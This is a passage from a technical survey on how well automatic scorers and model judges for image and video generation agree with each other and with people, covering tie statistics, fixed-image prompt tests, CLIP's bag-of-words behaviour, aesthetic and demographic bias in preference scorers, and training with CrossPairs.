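If two scorers measure the same thing but half of each one's variance is error, they correlate at 0.5. Averaging over many prompts cancels most of this error, which probably explains much of the rise from 0.26 to 0.82 in *MSBench*. The error remains in the scores for individual pictures, so two scorers can produce the same leaderboard and still give the top score to different pictures in best-of-n.

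Rankings often include too few generators to show much about how far scorers agree. *Generate Any Scene* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version tuned on web captions and another tuned on synthetic captions. On 400 captions that combined familiar elements in new ways, VQAScore, CLIPScore and ImageReward all ranked the synthetic-caption version first. VQAScore had been used to select the pictures for tuning, but the other two scorers had not, so their agreement is some reassurance. But if each scorer's top pick were random, all three would match one time in nine, and CLIPScore gave the synthetic-caption version only 0.2938 against 0.2927 for the web-caption version.

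Rankings can also change when the same judge scores the same generators again. *KnowVis* (2026) ranked ten image generators with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, repeated the scoring with the same judge, and then tried two other judges. No generator moved more than two places, but the rerun alone took Qwen Image 2.0 from fifth to third. A two-place difference between judges in that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they disagree. Changing the generator's random seed also adds noise. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, Qwen-Image led SANA 1.5 by 0.007 on one measure, with a spread of 0.008 over five seeds.

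Huang and colleagues estimated this kind of uncertainty by resampling their prompts 2,000 times. Kling 3.0 ranked third every time, but Wan2.6, officially fourth of 14, had a 95% interval for its rank of fourth to seventh. Changing the judge swapped only two generators in the overall ranking, and their scores were 0.04 points apart on a 100-point scale.

### Ties and the choice of statistic

Some scorers produce so few distinct values that the result depends on how ties are counted. With five yes-or-no questions, DSG can return only six different scores. *IsoVRBench* contains 8,000 pairs of videos in which one video is worse by design. LiFT, a preference-trained scorer that produced only ten distinct scores on these pairs, gave both videos the same score in 61% of them, while PickScore and VideoReward almost never did. When Li and colleagues counted ties as errors, PickScore came second of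 nine scorers and VisionReward seventh. When they left ties out, PickScore fell to fifth and VisionReward rose to second.

A developer can avoid many ties by using the probabilities a judge assigns to all possible scores instead of only the score it outputs. When the vision-language model Qwen3-VL gave each video a digit from 0 to 9, about half of the pairs in a sample tied. Averaging the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each, cut ties to below 1%. Asking for two decimal places did not help, because the model still used only nine distinct values.

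Ties that remain need a statistic that handles them sensibly. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, a study of scorers for machine translation, recommend counting a tie as correct when both sides have it:

$$\text{acc}=\frac{C+T_{AB}}{C+D+T_A+T_B+T_{AB}}.$$

Here $C$ and $D$ count the pairs that the two sides order the same way and in opposite ways, $T_A$ and $T_B$ count the pairs tied on only one side, and $T_{AB}$ counts those tied on both. In their example, the reference scores for six items are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A common version of Kendall's tau is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. But the first scorer gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second only nine, so their accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60.

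Averaging correlations over prompts can also leave cases out. If a scorer gives every output for a prompt the same score, the correlation for that prompt is undefined, and in practice the prompt drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues raised one scorer's average correlation considerably by rounding its scores into a few levels, which removed difficult cases. Their accuracy measure keeps every case, but it penalises scorers whose finely graded scores rarely tie, so they also choose a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie.

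The choice between standard statistics can also change which scorer appears to agree better with humans. On prompts with negation in *NegT2IBench* (2026), the benchmark's own evaluator matched human scores more closely than Qwen3-VL-32B by Kendall's tau (0.651 against 0.633) but less closely by Spearman's rho (0.728 against 0.765). Tau counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, while rho penalises large differences in rank more heavily. The two also treat ties differently.

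### Nine alignment scores on the same pictures

*JoLT* tests agreement among alignment scorers on unusually demanding prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 200 of them, each 30 to 80 words long and combining at least four things that don't normally go together. One describes a print shop in a flooded hotel atrium, with reed boats, mechanical clocks, stained-glass fish and citrus trees. Four methods for making very large images (DemoFusion, SEGA, ResDiT and JoLT) rendered every prompt at 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, all using the generator FLUX.2 Klein-9B. Four configurations of JoLT, used to test its components, bring the total to 1,600 images. The complete version of JoLT appears in both groups, so some images may be counted twice.

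Five of the nine scores are DSG with and without its dependency rule, VQAScore, and CLIPScore with two sizes of CLIP. Two more, TIT-Score and TIT-Score-LLM, turn the picture into text and compare that text with the prompt. The last two are Qwen-Image-Bench's alignment score and LMM4LMM's correspondence score, which is a single judgement of the whole picture.

Across the 36 pairs of scores, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.245 and the median 0.222. The only strong correlations were between the two versions of DSG, at 0.88, and the two versions of CLIPScore, at 0.61. Without those two pairs, the mean falls to about 0.22. No pair from different families exceeded 0.48, and LMM4LMM's correlation with every other score was between -0.08 and 0.08. Centring the scores within each prompt barely changed the mean correlation, to 0.249, so differences in prompt difficulty neither created nor hid much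 agreement.

*JoLT* concludes that the scores measure substantially different things. That is plausible, but errors peculiar to each scorer would also lower the correlations. So would the similarity of the images, since every method used the same generator and correlations tend to shrink when there is less variation to rank. The average scores for the four methods agree much better, as their rankings show:

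| Score | Order of the four methods, best first |
|---|---|
| DSG (both versions), TIT-Score, TIT-Score-LLM, Qwen-Image-Bench alignment | DemoFusion, ResDiT, SEGA, JoLT |
| VQAScore | ResDiT, DemoFusion, SEGA, JoLT |
| CLIPScore (both sizes) | DemoFusion, SEGA, ResDiT, JoLT |
| LMM4LMM correspondence | SEGA, JoLT, ResDiT, DemoFusion |
| HPSv2.1 | DemoFusion, JoLT, ResDiT, SEGA |
| PickScore | DemoFusion, JoLT, SEGA, ResDiT |
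| ImageReward | JoLT, DemoFusion, ResDiT, SEGA |

Five of the nine alignment scores give the same order, although the top two are nearly tied on Qwen-Image-Bench, at 53.1 and 53.0. VQAScore and the two CLIPScores each swap one adjacent pair in that order. These eight scores all rank JoLT last, but the ninth, LMM4LMM, does not.

DSG and LMM4LMM agree on only one of the six pairs of methods, both ranking SEGA above JoLT, so Kendall's tau is (1 - 5)/6, or -0.67. LMM4LMM's scores for those two methods, 0.371 and 0.367, are not significantly different, and counting them as a tie lowers tau to -0.83. The near-reversal could be due to chance, because random orderings of four methods give a tau of -0.67 or lower one time in six. LMM4LMM's scores for the four methods also span only 0.015, while its scores for individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.04.

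Of the three preference-trained scorers, HPSv2.1 and PickScore rank DemoFusion first, and ImageReward ranks JoLT first. But all three put those two methods in the top two places, which none of the nine alignment scores does.

*JoLT* also reports a user study in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers made 2,700 judgements on 120 prompts, comparing JoLT with each of the other methods. Asked which image matched the prompt better, they chose JoLT in 69.0% of comparisons with SEGA, 68.3% with ResDiT and 48.5% with DemoFusion, the last of which is indistinguishable from chance. Eight of the nine alignment scores therefore disagree with the workers on SEGA and ResDiT. LMM4LMM matches their choices better, though it still rates SEGA slightly above JoLT. The three preference-trained scorers, which *JoLT* excludes from its main evidence, match them best.

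That fit may reflect how people judged the images as well as how the scorers did. When workers in the same study chose the more artistically appealing image, JoLT's shares were 68.0% against SEGA, 71.0% against ResDiT and 46.3% against DemoFusion, all within three points of its shares for prompt match. The more appealing images may have matched the prompts better, or workers may have overrated the match because an image was attractive, especially when the prompt was long and the image crowded.

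*JoLT* attributes the split to the difference between checking elements one by one and judging the image as a whole. Its method is designed to add objects and textures that the prompt doesn't mention. If it filled the shelves behind the red mug with dozens of tiny cups and jars, a judge might fail to find the mug and answer "no" to several of DSG's questions, while the image as a whole could still seem to match the prompt.

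The explanation doesn't fit all the scores. *JoLT* counts VQAScore among the element-by-element checks, but VQAScore uses a single question about the whole prompt. Both CLIPScores also compare the whole picture with the prompt (or as much of it as fits into 77 tokens), and they rank JoLT last too. LMM4LMM is therefore the only holistic score that supports the explanation. A simpler possibility is that the extra detail actually crowds out some of what the prompt specifies, which *JoLT* suggests as a partial cause.

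Few developers generate images this large from prompts this crowded, so the scorers might agree more on ordinary images. JoLT's developers also chose how to evaluate it, and the alignment score they feature in their main results is the only one of the nine that doesn't rank their method last. They justify featuring that score because it agrees with their user study, and they publish the unfavourable scores in full, so readers can check their reasoning.

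### The same questions put to different judges

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) found far more agreement in *GenOlympiad* when they gave different judges the same narrowly defined task. Their benchmark for image generators contains prompts with strict requirements, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. To check the dice, a vision-language model draws a box around each one and reads its number. A short program then counts the boxes and adds the numbers. On 365 questions about pictures from five generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each of two GPT models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1, on 96.7% of answers, and the GPT models agreed with each other on 97.6%.

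In *JoLT*, by contrast, DSG, VQAScore and the TIT scores all ran on the same vision-language model but gave it different tasks, and scores from different families correlated at 0.48 at most. *GenOlympiad* kept the questions and changed the model, and the answers barely changed. Together, these results suggest that much of the disagreement between alignment scorers comes from asking different questions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also supports this, because the scorer closest to human judgments changed with the type of prompt. It was ImageReward for shape and texture, TIFA for counting, and VQAScore for complex prompts.

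Percentage agreement and rank correlation are different measures, however, and the former can be high by chance. If two judges each answered "no" at random 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. *GenOlympiad* does not report kappa, but even with a chance rate of 82%, agreement of 96.7% would give a kappa of about 0.82. Chance is therefore unlikely to account for the result.

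The way *GenOlympiad* collects evidence probably matters more. On 117 hard questions, its default judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% when it first drew boxes or lines. The program also does the arithmetic, so the judges have less room to differ. And if a model can't locate the relevant objects after repeated attempts, the benchmark withholds the task, which may remove some of the pictures that judges are most likely to disagree about. Hu and colleagues have therefore shown that judges agree when a procedure specifies what to look for, but not that they agree on prompt alignment in general.

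*MSBench* offers a closer test, because it compares two judges on several kinds of question with the same statistic. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B and Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite, two models from different families, the same instructions and the same videos. The Spearman correlations were:

| What the judges assessed | Single videos | Generator averages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about content | 0.88 | 0.98 |
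| Whether backgrounds stay consistent between shots | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Whether people and objects stay consistent between shots | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.26 | 0.82 |

The content figure of 0.88 is well above anything *JoLT* found between families, which supports the idea that using the same questions removes much of the disagreement. Agreement is lower in the other rows, so shared questions aren't always enough. Answering "Does the dog drop a ball?" requires little judgment, but a rating of physical plausibility depends on which flaws the judge detects and how severely it rates them. The gap may be exaggerated because the content score combines several answers, which cancels some errors, and because Doubao received five frames a second for the other three measures while Qwen received ten.

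Other studies of judges under a common protocol mostly fall between these extremes. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), scores from GPT, Gemini and Qwen judges had ordinary correlations of 0.48 to 0.63. *LabInstruct* (2026), which uses videos of laboratory procedures, compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 81 tasks at one level of the benchmark. The mean Spearman correlation across tasks was 0.415, and the judges agreed on 74.7% of the pairs of generators that neither scored as tied. Agreement was lower at the other level, and at both levels it was far below *GenOlympiad*'s 97%, so a shared protocol does not guarantee that judges are interchangeable.

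Evidence from video also suggests that very different kinds of scorer can agree moderately when their questions match. *When Cultures Move* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) compared CLIP similarities with ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro on 972 clips, generated from prompts such as an American eating dumplings at Bran Castle, in Romania. Correlations were 0.61 to 0.66 for the person, 0.40 to 0.53 for the action and 0.40 to 0.71 for the place. The correlation was near zero for the overall question, which CLIP assessed with the sentence "This image belongs to" followed by a country. Some of the agreement may reflect prompt difficulty, because each way of preparing the prompts yielded only one clip per prompt. Neither score could register the order of events, because CLIP averaged five frames and Gemini received only the middle one.

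Model judges can also agree because they share a tendency that people don't have. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had three vision-language models and a group of annotators decide which of two images showed stronger evidence of a particular value, or whether the two were about the same. The models agreed with one another on 74% of pairs (kappa 0.55), and the annotators on 54% (kappa 0.30). But the best model's kappa with the annotators' majority choice was only 0.30, and the other two models' were 0.12 to 0.14. Most of the disagreement between models and annotators came from ties, which the majority of annotators chose for 30 of 60 pairs and the majority of models for five.

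## Testing whether a scorer notices the wrong prompt

Two scorers can agree because both make the same mistake, so a developer also needs test cases with a known answer. The developer can make these easily by keeping the picture the same and changing the prompt. For example, they could score a photograph of a red mug to the left of a blue book twice, first with that description and then with "a red mug to the right of a blue book". A scorer that measures prompt alignment should give the first prompt the higher score. For the dog clip, the wrong prompt could put the sitting before the drop.

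### One picture and two prompts

Su and colleagues ran this test on several widely used scorers. If $x$ is the image, $c_w$ the correct prompt and $c_l$ the wrong one, they apply the Bradley-Terry formula to two prompts instead of two images:

$$P(c_w\succ c_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,c_w)-r(x,c_l)\big).$$

A scorer's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct prompt gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. With $N$ pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, or 5 points for 100 pairs, so a homemade test of that size can't distinguish 55% accuracy from guessing.

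Preference accuracy, the usual test, compares two images under one prompt, so an image with softer light can win even if it puts the mug in the wrong place. Prompts about positions or counts don't solve this, because someone still has to make sure that the two images look equally good. Scoring a single image against both the right prompt and a wrong one avoids the problem, because the image's appearance is the same in both cases.

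Holding the image constant does not remove shortcuts in the text, though. SugarCrepe, one of the benchmarks in the study, makes some of its wrong captions by adding an object or attribute that isn't in the image. Those captions will usually be longer than the correct ones, so a scorer that gave long prompts slightly lower scores would do well on them without using the image. One safeguard is to add a second image for which the other prompt is correct. A scorer that ignores images will prefer the same prompt both times, so it will get one of the two wrong.

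### Splitting a score into two parts

Su and colleagues explain the advantage of a fixed image by splitting the score. The image-only part is an image's average score over many prompts, and the remainder is whatever a particular prompt adds or takes away:

$$r_{\text{img}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[r(x,c)\big],\qquad \tilde r(x,c)=r(x,c)-r_{\text{img}}(x).$$

Comparing two images under one prompt leaves both parts in play:

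$$r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c)=\big[r_{\text{img}}(x_1)-r_{\text{img}}(x_2)\big]+\big[\tilde r(x_1,c)-\tilde r(x_2,c)\big].$$

When one image meets two prompts, the image-only part appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

$$r(x,c_1)-r(x,c_2)=\tilde r(x,c_1)-\tilde r(x,c_2).$$

Here is an example with invented scores, in which the average covers just the two prompts.

| Picture | Score for "mug to the left" | Score for "mug to the right" | Image-only part | Remainders |
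|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, mug on the left | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | +0.2 and -0.2 |
| Attractive, mug on the right | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | -0.1 and +0.1 |

This scorer passes the fixed-image test on both pictures. But if a user asks for the mug on the left, the attractive picture scores 1.8 points higher than the correct one, even though its mug is on the wrong side. Its looks raise its score by 2.1 points, and the misplaced mug lowers it by only 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct picture has a 14% chance of winning.

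So a scorer can give the right prompt a higher score than the wrong one every time and still choose the wrong picture. Best-of-n selection depends on how much the score changes with the prompt, compared with how much the image-only part of the score varies among the candidates. A developer should therefore record the size of the score gap between the two prompts as well as the share of correct answers.

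Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found the same problem in scorers that rate captions for a photograph. They added a single error to copies of captions, and every scorer rated the original higher than the faulty copy at least 93% of the time. But the difference in score between the two was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores in a pool of 16 captions. Choosing the top-scoring caption did not reduce how often the chosen caption mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph.

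The tests also included edits that kept the caption true. A scorer that uses only a language model's probability for the caption still scored the original higher 91% of the time, so much of its success on captions edited to be false may have come from the wording. A home-made test therefore needs a few harmless rewordings, such as "A blue book to the right of a red mug", which should score about as well as the original prompt.

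The remainder in Su and colleagues' split can also include a part that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the invented scorer adds 0.5 whenever the prompt contains "right", whatever the image. The second column of scores becomes 5.1 and 7.5, and the scorer now fails the test on the plain picture. Selection is unaffected, because both pictures get the same extra half point. Scoring both pictures with both prompts separates these effects:

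$$\big[r(x_1,c_1)-r(x_1,c_2)\big]-\big[r(x_2,c_1)-r(x_2,c_2)\big].$$

Any part of the score that depends only on the image or only on the prompt cancels out. The result in both versions of the example is 0.6, which is how much the score depends on the match between image and prompt.

### How common scorers do

Su and colleagues turned existing tests of visual understanding into pairs of prompts. Winoground has captions that mention the same things in different arrangements. SugarCrepe adds something to a caption, replaces something in it or swaps attributes between objects. WhatsUp covers positions, such as one object above another, and two benchmarks cover counting. For comparison, the last column below shows ordinary preference accuracy on the test pairs of ImageReward's dataset. All figures are percentages.

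| Scorer | Winoground | SugarCrepe, add | SugarCrepe, replace | SugarCrepe, swap | WhatsUp | Counting, CVBench | Counting, CountBench | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 | 57.1 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 96.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 | 61.6 |
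| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 91.9 | 81.9 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 98.3 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 | 56.6 |

On WhatsUp, the four older scorers do no better than chance. If a generator puts a mug on the wrong side, they will probably miss the error. They do much better when the wrong prompt names something that isn't in the picture, as in SugarCrepe's added and replaced items. All four do worse on swapped attributes, because the wrong prompt contains the same words as the correct one.

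HPSv3 handles positions far better, but ImageReward beats it on all three parts of SugarCrepe, so a newer scorer isn't necessarily better at catching every kind of error. Counting results also depend heavily on the benchmark. CLIP gets 82.6% on CountBench but only 57.8% on CVBench.

The last row is a vision-language model without preference training. Its score is the probability that it answers "Yes" to "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt. The model has the best result in every column except CountBench and human preference, where it comes last.

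### Why contrastive encoders treat text as a bag of words

CLIP can usually pick out an image's caption from the others in its training batch by the nouns alone. Suppose one caption in 1,000 shares a batch with a copy in which two objects have swapped places. A model that ignores arrangement can do no better than an even guess between those two, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, on that caption. If it gets everything else right, its average loss is about 0.0007, so learning about arrangement could lower the average by no more than that.

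Li and colleagues make a related argument with a simplified model of captions. Each caption has a topic $t$, such as mugs and books, and a version $v$, which is either correct or faulty. A share $\eta$ of all captions is correct, whatever the topic and the image. If the wrong captions in training come from other images, the ideal score is, up to a constant,

$$s^{*}(x,t,v)=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)\,b(v)}{p(t)\,b(v)}=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)},$$

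where $b(v)$ is the share of captions of that version. The term for correctness cancels, which leaves a score for how strongly the topic goes with the image. If the wrong caption is instead a copy with its version switched, the ideal score separates correct from faulty by $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$. With 90% of captions correct, that is about 2.2.

The argument depends largely on the simplification that correctness is a property of the caption alone. Whether "left" is correct depends on the picture, and captions with "left" should be more common beside pictures with the mug on the left. An ideal scorer with unlimited data would learn this association even from other images' captions. The better explanation for why real encoders fail to learn it is probably that the training loss barely rewards it.

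In the same paper, Li and colleagues trained a small scorer to prefer an image made from the right prompt over one made from a completely different prompt. On an existing set of labelled comparisons between generated images, it agreed with the labels 52.7% of the time, slightly below the 53.2% baseline from label frequency alone. Agreement rose to 56.0% when the rejected images used in training came from the same prompt with one detail changed. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the gain over the baseline is only suggestive.

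Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, asked where the information about which attribute belongs to which object is lost. They first confirmed the failure on computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the dataset.

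They then tested each encoder by itself. A linear classifier predicted the colour or other attribute of a particular object from CLIP's image embedding alone. It was right for 95% to 99% of test images, which showed object-attribute combinations absent from its training data. On text embeddings, accuracy was 99% to 100%. Chance was 12% or 25%. So both of CLIP's encoders record which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine between their embeddings doesn't reflect it.

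An invented example with three numbers per embedding shows how this can happen. The first number stands for "mug, book, red, blue". The image encoder uses the second number to record which object is red, and the text encoder uses the third.

- image of a red mug and a blue book: $(3,1,0)$
- "a red mug and a blue book": $(3,0,1)$
- "a blue mug and a red book": $(3,0,-1)$

Both captions have a cosine of 0.9 with the image. They differ along a direction that the image embedding doesn't use. If a linear map moves the third number in each text embedding into second place, the correct caption's cosine rises to 1 and the wrong one's falls to 0.8. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a map on captions with swapped attributes and report significant gains on three datasets, without retraining either encoder.

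This is good news for anyone with a large store of CLIP embeddings, but the study covers attributes and not spatial relations, so it doesn't show that CLIP's embeddings contain the mug's position. The 99% to 100% is also weaker evidence for text than it appears. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record only which attributes were present, the classifier still got 85% from those encoders' text embeddings, though only 66% from their image embeddings.

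CLIP's score can fall very little when a caption is altered. Li and colleagues compared 22,000 web captions with altered copies, in which they had changed colours, numbers or spatial words, reordered sentences, or replaced the ending with part of another image's caption. The median cosine similarity with the image was 0.303 for the originals and 0.294 for the altered copies. Differences between two pictures could easily mask a drop that small.

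But that median understates what CLIP can do. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after the 77 tokens that CLIP accepts, so the score could not change. Some edits, such as reordering sentences, may also leave a caption true. Even so, only a quarter of all pairs, or about 44% of those whose edits fell within that limit, showed a drop of 0.008 or more.

### How much of a preference score is about looks

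PickScore and HPSv2 use the same kind of cosine as CLIP. Training them on people's choices adds another difficulty, because people favor good-looking images. *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared scores for matching and mismatched prompts. When the prompt belonged to a different image, CLIP's score could fall close to zero, while PickScore's stayed relatively high.

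They traced this to a direction that all of a scorer's text embeddings share. If $u(c)$ is the text embedding and $v(x)$ the image embedding, the shared direction is the average text embedding, scaled to length 1:

$$V=\frac{\mathbb{E}_c[u(c)]}{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c[u(c)]\rVert},\qquad u(c)=u^{\perp}(c)+\eta(c)\,V.$$

Here $\eta(c)$ is the length of the prompt's embedding along $V$ (unrelated to the share of correct captions above). The score has two terms, $v(x)\cdot u^{\perp}(c)$ and $\eta(c)\,v(x)\cdot V$. The second hardly depends on what the prompt asks for. For PickScore, images with a high $v(x)\cdot V$ had rich detail and orderly layouts, while those with a low value were dull or had large blank areas. For CLIP, the second term was close to zero.

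This is nearly the same split as the one by Su and colleagues. For a scorer that multiplies two embeddings, the average over prompts is

$$r_{\text{img}}(x)=v(x)\cdot\mathbb{E}_c[u(c)]=\lVert \mathbb{E}_c[u(c)]\rVert\; v(x)\cdot V,$$

so both methods find the same image-only quantity. They differ only in whether its weight can vary from prompt to prompt.

Removing that quantity made it much easier to find the right image for a description among 5,000. PickScore's success rate rose from 54.0% to 67.6%, and HPSv2's from 42.3% to 67.9%. Presumably some attractive images had been ranking first for descriptions of other images. But most of the 5,000 images show different scenes, so the task tests topic more than arrangement. A corrected PickScore might still fail to tell a mug on the left from one on the right.

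ImageReward uses a different architecture, but it also seems to track how good an image looks. *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between ImageReward and an aesthetic score that doesn't use the prompt. The squared correlation is 0.46, so a straight-line fit on the aesthetic score alone would account for nearly half of the variance in ImageReward.

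The correlation may be higher here than in ordinary use. Bansal and colleagues mostly used good images damaged by effects such as blur, noise and warping. Heavy damage lowers the aesthetic score and can also make the mug hard to recognise, so the two scores may have fallen together for a legitimate reason. A correlation among undamaged images for the same prompt would be more useful for planning best-of-n selection.

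An image-only preference can also depend on the people in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared sets of images that differed in the subject's perceived race or gender but not in the rest of the scene. This reverses the fixed-image test, since the image changes in a way the prompt leaves open and an alignment score should not change. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last.

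VQAScore ranked images of White people above those of Black people when the description was positive, and below them when it was negative. Because this bias depends on the prompt, subtracting an image-only part of the score would not remove it. Scores for images of people at work also rose and fell with the share of women in their occupation in US labour statistics.

These preferences affect the images when someone optimises the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted its starting noise to raise each score. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. With HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the images that started with a Black subject ended with one that a classifier labelled White, although the prompts didn't mention race. The exact figures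 depend on those classifiers, but changes this large are hard to attribute to classifier error alone.

### What preference training takes away

Judging images by their looks and treating prompts as bags of words might explain the errors of scorers that use CLIP or BLIP. HPSv3 starts from a model that does well on these tests, so its errors need another explanation. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they identify as its base model. HPSv3 was 10.2 points better at predicting human preferences, but it scored 16.6 points lower on Winoground, 11.0 lower on WhatsUp and 17 to 24 lower on the three parts of SugarCrepe.

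Ma, Shui and colleagues, who built HPSv3, name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as its base. If they are right, some of the gap in this comparison comes from the difference between two generations of Qwen, and the loss from preference training could be smaller than 16.6 points.

A more controlled experiment in the same paper confirms the loss. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller model, on ImageReward's preference pairs. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average over the eight tests of visual understanding fell from 85.4% to 78.4%, with an 18-point drop on WhatsUp. The same average fell from 76.1% to 69.4% for SmolVLM2-2.2B. Training on preference pairs evidently does little to maintain a model's use of spatial information, since the model can often predict which image people preferred from how attractive each one is.

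They tried several standard ways to prevent this kind of forgetting, including training less of the model. Using LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights instead of changing them all, preserved slightly more visual understanding but made the model worse at predicting preferences. Training only the last four layers instead of the last nine gave a similar result. Stopping early didn't help either. Visual understanding was worse at the earlier checkpoints, which is evidence against simple overfitting.

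Another remedy was to average the weights of the original and the trained model:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}.$$

Merging did not preserve both abilities well. Preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda=1$, where there is no merging. At intermediate values, visual understanding fell below a straight line joining its values at the two ends, and it was especially poor when $\lambda$ was small.

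The third remedy, which Su and colleagues call calibration, kept the model's own "Yes" probability as the score and trained it on preference pairs. It preserved most of the visual understanding but lost about 2 points of preference accuracy. Part of that loss may come from the formula, which applies $\sigma$ to the difference between the two images' probabilities. That difference is at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model can never give the preferred image more than a 73% chance of winning. Multiplying the difference by a constant before applying $\sigma$ would remove that limit and might make calibration more competitive.

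### Training on the same kind of pair

The remedy that worked was to train on the fixed-image test itself. Su and colleagues call the new pairs CrossPairs. Each consists of one image, a correct prompt and a wrong one, and the loss is the usual

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,c_w)-r(x,c_l)\big)=-\log\sigma\big(\tilde r(x,c_w)-\tilde r(x,c_l)\big).$$

Adding any function of the image to the score leaves this loss unchanged, so the scorer can't lower it by responding to light or sharpness. In the invented example, an ordinary pair with the plain picture as the winner for "left" has a loss of 1.95, which training could reduce by giving plain pictures higher scores in general. The corresponding CrossPair for the plain picture has a loss of 0.51, and only a bigger gap between its scores for "left" and "right" will reduce it.

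The pairs need no new images or human labels. Su and colleagues made 37,444 of them from existing datasets by swapping attributes between objects, reversing relations such as left and right, and changing counts by one. One source, ColorSwap, already contains suitable alternatives, such as a black mug with red liquid and a red mug with black liquid. Su and colleagues then mixed the CrossPairs with 119,765 ordinary preference pairs from ImageReward's dataset, so that CrossPairs were about 24% of the total. The table gives the results, again in percentages.

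| Version of Qwen3-2B | Human preference | Average of eight tests | Winoground | WhatsUp | Relations, CVBench | Counting, CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 |
| Preference pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 |
| Preference pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 |

CrossPairs restored the average without lowering preference accuracy, and it raised counting accuracy well above the original model's. But it recovered only about half of the loss on Winoground. On CVBench's spatial relations, the scorer trained with CrossPairs did worse than the one trained without it, even though the new training data included thousands of reversed relations.

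The format of the pairs seems to matter as well as their content. When Su and colleagues trained on the same material as ordinary questions and answers alongside the preference pairs, the results averaged 82.2% on the eight tests and 65.2% on preferences, both slightly below CrossPairs.

The tests have the same form as the training data, with one image and a prompt altered by a rule, so a scorer could learn to recognise such alterations without becoming better at judging generated images. To check, Su and colleagues used a part of MJ-Bench in which people had marked which of two generated images better fits a prompt. Accuracy rose from 62.4% without CrossPairs to 68.0% with them, though the improved scorer still gets about a third of these pairs wrong. The gain was largest for counting, at 8.9 points, but accuracy also rose by 6.9 points for actions, which none of the altered prompts covered.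 These results are better evidence than the first set of tests.

### Effects on selection and tuning

Su and colleagues used each scorer to choose one image out of 50 and then checked the choice with GenEval's object detector. The percentages below, for two fast generators, are the share of chosen images that passed.

| Scorer that chose the image | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-Schnell |
|---|---|---|
| With CrossPairs | 64.5 | 78.1 |
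| HPSv3 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| ImageReward | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| VQAScore | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| PickScore | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| HPSv2 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| CLIP | 57.3 | 75.7 |

The scorer with CrossPairs leads on both generators by a little over 2 points. With four candidates, its lead over the best rival is 0.5 or 0.6 points, which is within the noise from drawing different candidates. The lead becomes clear from 16 candidates on SD-Turbo and from 30 on FLUX.1-Schnell. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that gives ratings in words.

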